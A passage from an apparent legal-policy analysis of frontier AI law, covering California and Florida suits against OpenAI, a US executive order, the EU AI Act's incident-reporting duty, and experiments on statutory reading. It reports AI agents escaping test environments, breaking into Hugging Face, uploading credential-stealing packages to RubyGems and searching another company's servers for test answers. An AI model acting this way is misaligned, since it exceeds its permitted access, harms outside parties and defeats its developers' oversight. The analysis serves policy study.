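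Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, is mainly about a different kind of harm, the effects of ChatGPT on its users, especially children. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence, product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). One developer may therefore have to satisfy several states' general laws, which carry different penalties and lack the shared wording that makes the three frontier AI statutes easier to follow.

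### A federal disclaimer and an older power

Something similar happened in Washington, where the general law was export control. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The review can last up to 30 days, and the order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, adds that the president could not have imposed licensing this way without authority from Congress.

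Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may issue such an order. Before the models returned on July 1, OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

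The order's disclaimer was accurate, but it described only that order. It did not limit the government's power under export law, just as SB 53's short list of duties did not limit the UCL. A reader who took "no mandatory licensing" to mean that the government could not stop a release would have been wrong within two weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a developer can still legally decline a review.

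The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In October, Conner's Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. A classified benchmark with a fixed passing score may well be a rule, but a developer that can't read it gets none of a rule's usual benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret while publishing a screen based on computing or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review. That would be a clear improvement, since knowing that a review is coming would not help anyone cheat the way knowing the exact tests might.

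### Reach versus notice

General laws apply to harms that nobody foresaw. SB 53 had no clear provision for hundreds of agents searching another company's servers for test answers, but the UCL covered this without an amendment. The investigation also produced the figure of 80 incidents, which reporting under SB 53 had not made public. A developer that looks for gaps in a statute gains less from finding one if a broad law covers the same conduct.

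The drawback of a broad law is that developers can't look up what it requires. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, announcing the suit, called the law simple and told developers not to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That instruction is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify which safeguards are proper, which developers would need to know. In the lead paint and opioid cases, two courts applied the old doctrine of public nuisance to companies that had marketed legal products and reached opposite results.

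Broad laws also give the official who enforces them a great deal of power, as Schauer would have predicted. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside systems in 2026 too, and the Attorney General chose to sue OpenAI. There may be good reasons for that choice, such as the scale of OpenAI's incidents, but the UCL doesn't require the state to give any.

A less obvious drawback is that both suits use the companies' own statements against them. The Attorney General uses OpenAI's assurances that it was careful, and the nonprofits use executives' warnings that AI is dangerous. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to say less about their precautions and about AI's dangers. That should worry a state that, like California, wants companies to publish detailed safety plans. Developers seem more likely to withhold warnings than assurances, since a company can avoid liability for an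 assurance by keeping it.

Uncertainty about a broad law matters less when the conduct is extreme. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI kept running tests for weeks after signs of escape, and most developers could have guessed that a court might object. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a company that monitors its tests well but has one unexpected escape. That company could face the same claims, and it cannot find out beforehand how much monitoring is enough.

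### Clauses that settle the relationship

A drafter can decide how much of the general law still applies alongside a new statute. The table shows four ways of setting this and how each might have affected California's suit against OpenAI.

| Clause | Sample wording | Effect on the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | "This Act does not limit any duty or remedy under other law." | It goes ahead |
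| Presumption of reasonable care | "A court shall presume that a developer used reasonable care in a test if it followed its published framework, unless it ignored signs of danger." | It goes ahead if the state proves that OpenAI ignored the signs |
| Safe harbour | "A developer is not liable for a model's escape if an outside evaluator had confirmed within the previous 30 days that the test environment had no route to the internet." | The claims about the escape fail only if OpenAI had that confirmation, and the claims about misleading statements continue |
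| Preemption | "No state may use any law, including a general law, to regulate how a developer trains or tests a frontier model." | The claims about testing probably fail, and the rest are arguable |

A savings clause does not always preserve the lawsuits it appears to cover. A federal law on car safety stated that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag. It did so because the federal government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have taken that choice away. A legislature that wants lawsuits to continue should therefore state that its requirements are minimums and that it has not judged stricter requirements to be excessive.

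A rebuttable presumption leaves room for unusual cases. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, presumed that a developer had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination if it met the law's detailed duties, but let the state prove otherwise. The benefit to companies depends on how easily the state can rebut the presumption. Under SB 53, a presumption would also reward developers for making vague promises in their frameworks.

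A safe harbour offers more certainty. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes conform to one of several named frameworks. SB 53 also has a small safe harbour, which lets a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following any federal reporting scheme that the state designates as equivalent. A safe harbour is an optional rule within a standard, so a developer with a better method can ignore the rule and defend its method in court. The listed precautions can go out of date and keep protecting companies known to be careless, so the clause should expire after a year or two unless the legislature or an agency renews it. It should also state that failing to qualify for the safe harbour is not evidence of fault, or courts may treat the listed precautions as compulsory.

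Preemption clauses need the most careful wording, because a few words can decide whether general laws still apply. The Federal Boat Safety Act stopped states from enforcing "a law or regulation" different from the federal ones. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife was killed by a boat's propeller sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. The Supreme Court let the suit continue, partly because "a law" suggested a specific enactment and not the general law of negligence. Ten years earlier, most of the justices had read a ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising as blocking some ordinary damages claims. If Congress preempts state AI laws without mentioning general laws, courts could spend years deciding whether suits like California's can proceed.

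The most promising option for a state is probably to combine a savings clause with a narrow safe harbour for testing. The savings clause would let the Attorney General sue over harms the drafters missed, and a careful developer would know from the safe harbour what to do before its next hacking test. The safe harbour should never cover false statements, because a company can avoid making them without knowing any containment science.

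## The EU AI Act: a general duty filled in by guidance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, whereas SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely. The Act leaves most of the detail to guidelines and a code of practice, which are easier to change than legislation. A developer therefore has to find out what those documents add and whether it must obey them.

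### The number and the standard behind it

These duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's counterpart to a frontier model. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that led the field in 2024 might no longer qualify, even though it could help with a cyberattack just as well as before.

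The Act combines this standard with a numerical threshold, presuming that a model qualifies if its developer trains it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The models in the table are invented.

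| General-purpose model | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations, among the best | Frontier model | Presumed to qualify |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, far behind the best | Not covered | Presumed to qualify, but the developer can try to rebut this |
| 6 × 10^24 operations, as capable as the best | Not covered | Not presumed to qualify, but the Commission can designate it |

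An outdated threshold therefore does less damage in Europe, because the presumption can be corrected in both directions. The Commission can also change the threshold through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the state's threshold.

### What binds, and what a signatory gains

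The Act binds developers, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties.

The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. They set out its reading of the Act and do not bind developers or courts. But EU courts expect the Commission to follow its published enforcement policies or give a good reason for departing from them, so developers who rely on the guidelines get some protection.

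Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which is voluntary. OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined in 2025. A signatory gains three things:

- It can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. Other developers have to show that their own methods are adequate.
- The Commission has said that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust".
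- The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the code isn't a safe harbour. Breaking it isn't a violation in itself either, whereas SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework legally binding. The EU's arrangement is the closest any legislature has come to Schuett and colleagues' proposal to start with principles and add detail as regulators learn.

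### One duty through every layer

Article 55 requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The table lists the texts that address this duty, from most to least authoritative.

| Text | What it contributes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(c) | "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" | Binding |
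| Article 3(49) | Limits the term to an AI system's malfunctions and other incidents that cause one of four kinds of harm, "directly or indirectly" | Binding |
| Recital 115 | Describes cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" | Aid to interpretation |
| Guidelines, paragraph 103 | Adds "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" | The Commission's view |
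| Code, Measure 9.3 | Requires a first report on such a breach within five days | Voluntary |

The code turns the standard "without undue delay" into a rule with a deadline. The Commission has also issued a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The four kinds of harm in Article 3(49) are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The lower layers add cybersecurity breaches, which the binding text does not mention. Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion depends largely on whether the Act can legitimately be read to cover such breaches.

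### The argument from purpose

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act required a report only if one interprets the reporting duty in light of its purpose.

The difficulty began when legislators added rules on general-purpose models to a bill about AI systems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the Act, a model is mainly a set of weights, and a system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. The drafters reused the definition of a serious incident without adapting it to models.

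This mismatch may matter less for agents, since an agent is a model connected to tools and could well count as a system. The list of harms is a bigger obstacle. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing public suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, and LawAI notes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. OpenAI probably did not have to file a report under the binding text alone.

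The argument for a wider reading is that the duty exists to tell the AI Office about dangers it cannot observe itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems as an "early warning system". A regulator would want to be warned about a hacking model that escapes its developer's control.

The meaning of a breach "related to the model" in the guidelines is still disputed. The phrase could cover only attacks on the model, such as the theft of its weights. LawAI points out that the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, so the model itself can commit the breach. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that copies its own weights breaches its developer's security, not an outsider's. A simpler argument is that OpenAI's models first had to escape OpenAI's own test environment. That escape was a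 breach related to the model, whether or not the attack on Hugging Face was also one.

The code supports LawAI more directly. It lists cyber offence as a risk developers must manage and calls for a report if a model's "involvement" led, even indirectly, to a serious breach.

The purposive reading leaves the limits of the duty unclear. LawAI suggests that the duty could already extend to sharp increases in other risks, such as loss of control or harmful manipulation. A "serious incident" would then be almost anything the AI Office would like to know about, and a developer could not tell in advance what to report. LawAI also asks the Commission to amend its guidelines, which suggests that the present text is not clear enough.

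OpenAI seems not to have read the duty that broadly. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company filed no formal report. The article's first sentence implies that EU rules required one, but a later passage says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Someone who read only the opening would think this contested reading was settled law.

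### How EU courts read a statute

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considers a provision's wording together with its context and purpose. It gives purpose more weight than most American judges do, even where the wording seems clear.

*Sturgeon v. Condor* (2009) shows how far the EU's Court of Justice can go beyond a law's text. An EU regulation gave passengers fixed compensation if an airline cancelled their flight, but for delays it provided only help such as meals and, after five hours, a refund. The court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim the same compensation as those whose flights are cancelled. It relied on the regulation's aim of protecting passengers, a recital that mentioned long delays, and the principle of equal treatment. In the United States, filling such a gap would normally require an amendment.

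The court also relies on purpose because the AI Act exists in 24 languages, all equally authentic, so nobody can settle a dispute by parsing the English text alone. In *Stauder v. City of Ulm* (1969), the court interpreted a decision that let people on welfare buy cheap butter. The German version required a coupon bearing the buyer's name, but other versions required only some way of linking the coupon to the buyer. The court chose the less intrusive meaning because it was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose. The court would give little weight to a comma like the one in the US autodialler definition if other language versions lacked it.

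The word "property" in the AI Act raises the same problem. The German version refers to "Sachschäden", which normally means damage to physical things. The French word, "biens", can include intangible assets. German readers would probably exclude stolen data, while French readers might include it. The court would have to choose one meaning for all the language versions, and the purpose of incident reporting would be an obvious guide.

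EU law also limits how far a court can rely on a law's purpose. A recital cannot override an article, and the court will not interpret clear words so that they lose all effect. In *Könecke* (1984), it held that a penalty needs a "clear and unambiguous" legal basis. The court might therefore accept that the duty covers cyberattacks but be reluctant to let the Commission fine a developer that had relied on the narrower wording.

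### The same words before a US judge

If Congress had enacted the same definition, an American judge would probably start with its list of harms, which does not include cyberattacks. The judge would treat the recitals like a purpose clause and, since *Loper Bright*, would not have to defer to the Commission's guidelines. A developer could also cite the Rio music player case, in which the court followed a definition that left the law almost useless.

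Reading a statute by its words can also make it broader. In a 2026 case about a procurement law, the federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the phrase "otherwise manipulate". The Defense Department had excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. LawAI reports that the majority used a dictionary definition under which manipulating something can mean operating or controlling it skilfully, with no bad intent. Under that reading, the law could cover almost any deliberate design choice. The dissenting judge concluded from the legislative history that Congress had been worried about hostile interference. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

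### Is testing outside the Act?

Even a broad definition of a serious incident doesn't help if the Act doesn't apply to the models involved. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, developers' duties apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

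Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, relies on this exclusion. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him telling Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service.

Those who want the Act to apply can also point to its text:

- Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.
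- Recital 115 expects a report when a model's development causes a serious incident.
- Recital 97 itself says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- Article 2(8) ends by stating that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The last of these is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not such a trial. The others are stronger, but they could mean only that a developer, once it sells the model, has to consider what happened during development. LawAI mentions an intermediate view, under which a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but the Commission cannot enforce compliance until the model launches. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies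 not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because they never release it.

An unnamed Commission official described a simpler test to Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Commission officials compare such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

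The comparison gives a reason to regulate such tests, but it does not show that this Act does. A law on selling medicines would not usually cover a virus escaping from a laboratory, because the laboratory has not put the virus on sale. The official's phrase resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant "impact on the Union market". But that definition describes which risks count, whereas the exclusion depends on whether a developer has supplied the model.

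The better argument against OpenAI rests on when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased research model played the largest part in the intrusion, but agents running Sol were also involved. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, 2026, while the incident was under way and before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. If Sol was on the EU market by then, tests of it were no longer "prior to" its release. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report omitting the research model would have lacked "relevant information".

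That argument is persuasive, but it makes the duty depend on when a developer happens to launch its model. Had OpenAI postponed Sol's launch until August, the same intrusion might not have been reportable. The exclusion probably protects a developer whose escaped model was never on the market, although the EU courts have not yet ruled on this.

### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and used it for the first time later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

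In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies when describing its first requests to developers of the most advanced models. One topic of these requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

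On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing a formal investigation into each company and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

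Stanciuc also reports a theory that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory could avoid part of the dispute over testing. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI used what it learned in testing when it assessed the models it sells, and would not have to prove that the unreleased model was itself on the market. Article 55's reference to development supports this approach.

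### Easier to update, harder to look up

The EU's layered rules have advantages. The Commission added cyberattacks to its guidelines a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, without asking the Parliament to reopen the Act. The code gives signatories a five-day deadline, which would look oddly specific in a statute covering everything from chatbots to medical devices. If new evidence shows that five days is too long, a code is easier to change than a regulation.

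The Commission can formally amend the compute threshold but not the definition of a serious incident, which was the part that fitted badly. It could only publish an interpretation of that definition and hope that courts would accept it. The US Federal Communications Commission did much the same with the definition of an autodialler, and courts eventually rejected its view. The European Commission has better prospects because EU judges give more weight to a law's purpose, but a developer deciding whether to file a report cannot be sure that courts will accept the Commission's interpretation.

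The layers also make the law hard to look up. A compliance officer has to read the articles, recitals, guidelines, code and reporting form, and remember which of them are binding. Even the voluntary code needs interpreting: the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of a single commitment, on who in a company is responsible for risk. A large developer with a legal department can use that kind of analysis. But a journalist who looks up the Act's definition of a serious incident will find nothing about hacking, and could reasonably tell readers that the EU does not require companies to report it.

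On the three measures, "serious incident" is unclear to anyone who reads only the Act. The guidelines make it somewhat clearer, although they do not define "serious". A signatory can easily apply the five-day deadline once it knows that the duty exists. The fit is good for dangerous models already on the market and poor for unreleased ones. An amendment could put the most important missing words into the binding text:

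> For a general-purpose AI model, "serious incident" also means an event in which the model enters another organisation's computer system without permission. Despite Article 2(8), a provider that has placed a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the Union market shall report such an event even if it occurs during testing or involves an unreleased model.

| Event | Act's definition alone | With the guidelines and code | With the amendment |
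|---|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion into Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| The RubyGems incident | Probably not reportable | Arguable | Arguable |
| A similar intrusion involving only unreleased models | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

The amendment attaches the duty to the company, so the date of a product launch would no longer matter. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the duty covers RubyGems, because the registry accepts packages from the public and uploading a malicious one may not count as entering without permission. The amendment would also require an American company to report an intrusion that began and ended in the United States. The EU could limit the duty to events that affect people or computers in Europe, but a developer may not know where a server is until well after its model has broken in.

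## Experiments on how lawyers and the public read statutes

Lawyers and judges usually argue about what a statute means to its readers without asking any readers. Since Diver proposed testing laws on a sample of their readers, psychologists and law professors have run many roughly similar experiments. Most used contracts or simple invented rules, not AI statutes, so they are better evidence of how people read in general than of how they would read any particular Act.

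### Definitions in the middle of sentences

*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. The contracts had far more passive verbs, rare words, oddly placed capitals and "center-embedded" clauses. A center-embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in "A developer whose model, including any copy that another company has altered, injures someone shall report the injury." The reader has to remember "a developer" until reaching "shall report".

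In two experiments with 184 people, readers, even experienced ones, understood and remembered less of extracts with these features than of rewritten versions. Embedded clauses reduced recall the most. MIT News' *Objection* reports that replacing rare words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" also helped, but that passive verbs and odd capitals did not make the documents harder to understand. Drafters still have a reason to avoid the passive, because "incidents shall be reported" doesn't identify who has to report them.

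The researchers later gave the same task to 105 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports how much each group recalled:

| | Original extract | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | Over 50% |

Non-lawyers reading the plain version did about as well as lawyers reading the original. They still forgot half of it, so a drafter can't expect the public to remember even a well-written definition if it has several conditions and exceptions.

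Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain extracts as better written than the originals and equally enforceable. Adams on Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* objects that the enforceability result is uninformative because the researchers designed both versions to mean the same thing. It also calls the originals extreme. One of them used "inter se", which appeared in only 21 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days.

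A more serious objection in the same critique is that the extracts may have left out phrases lawyers argue over, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Lawyers often keep a phrase because courts have interpreted it, which is why SB 1047's drafters liked "reasonable care". A survey that leaves out such phrases can't show that lawyers would give them up.

### Why laws come out this way

In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 people to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about people committing them. Embedded clauses appeared in 48.1 percent of the sentences in the laws but only 5.8 percent of those in the stories.

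Stories differ from laws in many ways, so a second experiment used a closer comparison. In it, 80 people wrote some laws as a lawmaker and described others as a tour guide warning foreign visitors. Embedded clauses appeared in 54.6 percent of sentences in the laws and 25.7 percent of those in the descriptions. Martínez and colleagues think that people use unusual grammar to give a law authority, much as they use rhyme in a magic spell. A drafter could explain a duty to an imaginary visitor before putting it into legal form.

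The first experiment also tested whether editing makes laws convoluted. In half of the trials, participants received extra details only after finishing a draft. They did not embed significantly more clauses in these trials than when they had all the details from the start. This is weak evidence about legislatures, because the participants revised each text at most once, while several committees amended SB 1047 over six months.

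In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) compared every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 with other writing from the period and concluded that efforts to simplify legal texts had largely failed.

### What an ordinary word covers

American judges looking for a word's ordinary meaning often consult dictionaries, and some now search large databases of published English. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, tested whether these sources match people's own judgements, using Hart's example of a vehicle. The first experiment divided 206 people into three groups and asked about ten objects:

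- One group simply decided whether each object was a vehicle.
- Another group saw only a dictionary definition.
- The last group saw only sentences from news articles and a list of words that often appear near "vehicle".

To stop the second and third groups from using what they already knew, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac".

The dictionary group's answers were fairly close to ordinary judgements. But only half of the people using news data counted a bus, and most of them rejected aeroplanes and bicycles, which most people consider vehicles. Journalists usually write "vehicle" when they mean a car, so the data showed the word's typical use rather than everything it covers. A judge who finds no examples of "vehicle" meaning an aeroplane should not conclude that the word excludes aeroplanes.

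Tobia then tested 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public on 25 objects. The three groups gave very similar answers, and each split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. The odds of answering "yes" were 0.30 times as high for people relying on their own sense of the word as for people using the dictionary, and 0.04 times as high for people using news data as for dictionary users. For example, if three in four dictionary users counted an object, these ratios would imply that about 47 percent of people using their own judgement and 11 percent of those using news data would count it.

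The last experiment tested ten words, including "weapon" and "food", on 2,835 people. One group saw a full dictionary entry and another saw only the definition, without its examples. The odds of a "yes" were 1.55 times as high with only the definition. This suggests that examples can lead people to read a term more narrowly, so a drafter who adds examples to a definition should also state that they don't limit it.

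Across the studies, the dictionary and the database differed from ordinary judgements 20 to 35 percent of the time on average, and 80 to 100 percent of the time on the hardest objects. Defining a term in the statute is therefore safer than relying on a judge to choose the right dictionary.

The similarity between judges and the public is reassuring, but these judges were sorting objects rather than deciding a case. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a law on stolen vehicles did not cover an aeroplane. The Court considered two things that a survey about a single word leaves out: the words around "vehicle", which suggested things that move on land, and whether the law had given the defendant fair warning.

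### Canons and technical terms

When the Supreme Court relied on the series-qualifier canon in *Duguid*, Justice Alito asked for evidence about how people read. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) provides some of that evidence. It tested many of the courts' canons on 4,500 Americans and a sample of law students. Each participant judged hypothetical cases in which a court would apply a particular canon.

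Many of the results reflected what Tobia and colleagues call "intuitive anti-literalism", meaning that people adjust the scope of words to fit the context. For example, a laboratory sign that reads "Everyone must wear goggles" plainly doesn't apply to people in the street outside. Judges who enforce a literal meaning in the name of the ordinary reader may therefore be enforcing a meaning that ordinary readers don't share.

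Other canons, such as the presumption that a new law applies only to the future, express legal values rather than habits of grammar. Tobia and Slocum (2022), in *The Interpretation of Law*, tested some of these canons on 1,520 people and argue that some also describe how ordinary people read.

In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023), participants deferred to legal experts on what legal terms mean. This helps a drafter who needs a technical term, but only if the term looks technical, unlike "publisher" in Section 230 or "incident" in the EU AI Act.

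### When text and purpose disagree

Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians, and an ambulance drives in to save one. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) studied cases like this, where a rule's text and purpose conflict. Both affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule, but the text had more influence. People gave more weight to the rule's moral purpose when encouraged to answer spontaneously, and kept closer to the text when encouraged to analyze the case.

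*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, found the same general preference for the text in 15 countries, though its strength varied. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023). Legal experts were more likely than others to set aside their own view of whether the act was wrong. People also relied more on the text when they had to match a stranger's answer without communicating. This is a practical argument for precise wording, because companies, regulators and judges often have to reach the same answer separately.

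These results and anti-literalism can both be true, although they seem to conflict. People may use context to decide what a rule's words cover, then hesitate to excuse an act that the words clearly forbid.

The difference between quick and careful readers may also explain some of the public reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. Someone who reads a headline about a dangerous event and a law on dangerous AI may assume that OpenAI had to report the event, while a lawyer who checks the deception clause's five conditions is less sure. The public may therefore see a violation where the statute has a gap, even if nobody has misreported the law.

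### Do specific commands work better?

Kaplow predicted that people comply more when they can easily learn what the law requires. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith tested a related idea in 2018 by asking people to edit a document. Some received general instructions and others detailed ones. The researchers also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether someone would review the work. People with detailed instructions edited better.

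The experiment supports using rules where the rule-maker knows more about the task than the person doing it. For example, an editor benefits from a list of errors to correct. But an AI developer may know more than the legislature about testing models, so detailed instructions could direct it towards the wrong tests. The experiment is more relevant to reporting duties, where the state knows what it wants reported and the developer would otherwise have to guess.

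### Finding ambiguity with language models

Diver thought that testing drafts on readers would be expensive. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that uses language models as the readers. The researchers tested it on AI principles rather than statutes. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and asked five other models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

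He and colleagues measure disagreement with a quantity called entropy. If p is the share of readers who answer "yes", the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 readers, one dissenter gives 0.41 and four give 0.92.

The researchers created 12 readers from one model by telling it to interpret each principle in 12 ways, such as narrowly, broadly or under a particular legal canon. Another model then rewrote five of the most disputed principles. The table shows three of the results, averaged over 5,000 new conversations.

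| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy and property rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

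The first revision clearly weakens the duty, although most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A chatbot that supplies a cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original principle, but it plainly satisfies the new one. The readers may agree more often just because the revised principle requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent readings won't necessarily match what the rule-maker intended. In Diver's terms, their method measures clarity but not fit.

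The method is therefore more useful for finding ambiguity than for fixing it. Before passing SB 53, the Legislature could have asked several models to apply the deception clause to 200 invented incidents, then examined the incidents on which they disagreed. An incident involving a hacking test that went wrong might have exposed the problem with "this behavior". Agreement would be less informative, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Nobody has yet shown that disagreement among models predicts disagreement among judges.

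### Summaries of SB 53 compared with its text

Most voters never see a statute's definitions, so a mistake in a summary can matter more to them than bad grammar in the law. The table compares some published descriptions of SB 53 with the enacted text.

| Published description | Enacted text | Example that the description gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | A risk of a nerve gas attack that would kill 20 people and seriously injure 200 |
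| The maximum penalty from an earlier draft | At most $1 million per violation | The most a company could owe for one violation |
| Companies report incidents that cause death, injury or over $1 billion in damage | They must also report some deception by models, even if it harms nobody | A harmless deception that meets all five conditions |
| Companies report loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | A model that escapes but injures nobody |

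Several summaries, including a legislative analysis, make the first mistake. The third appeared in the background paper for the August 2026 hearing, and the fourth in a press release on Senator Wiener's website. These mistakes don't all favour one side. The first and third make the law seem narrower than it is, and the fourth makes it seem broader. They look more like ordinary slips than the campaign claims about SB 1047 did.

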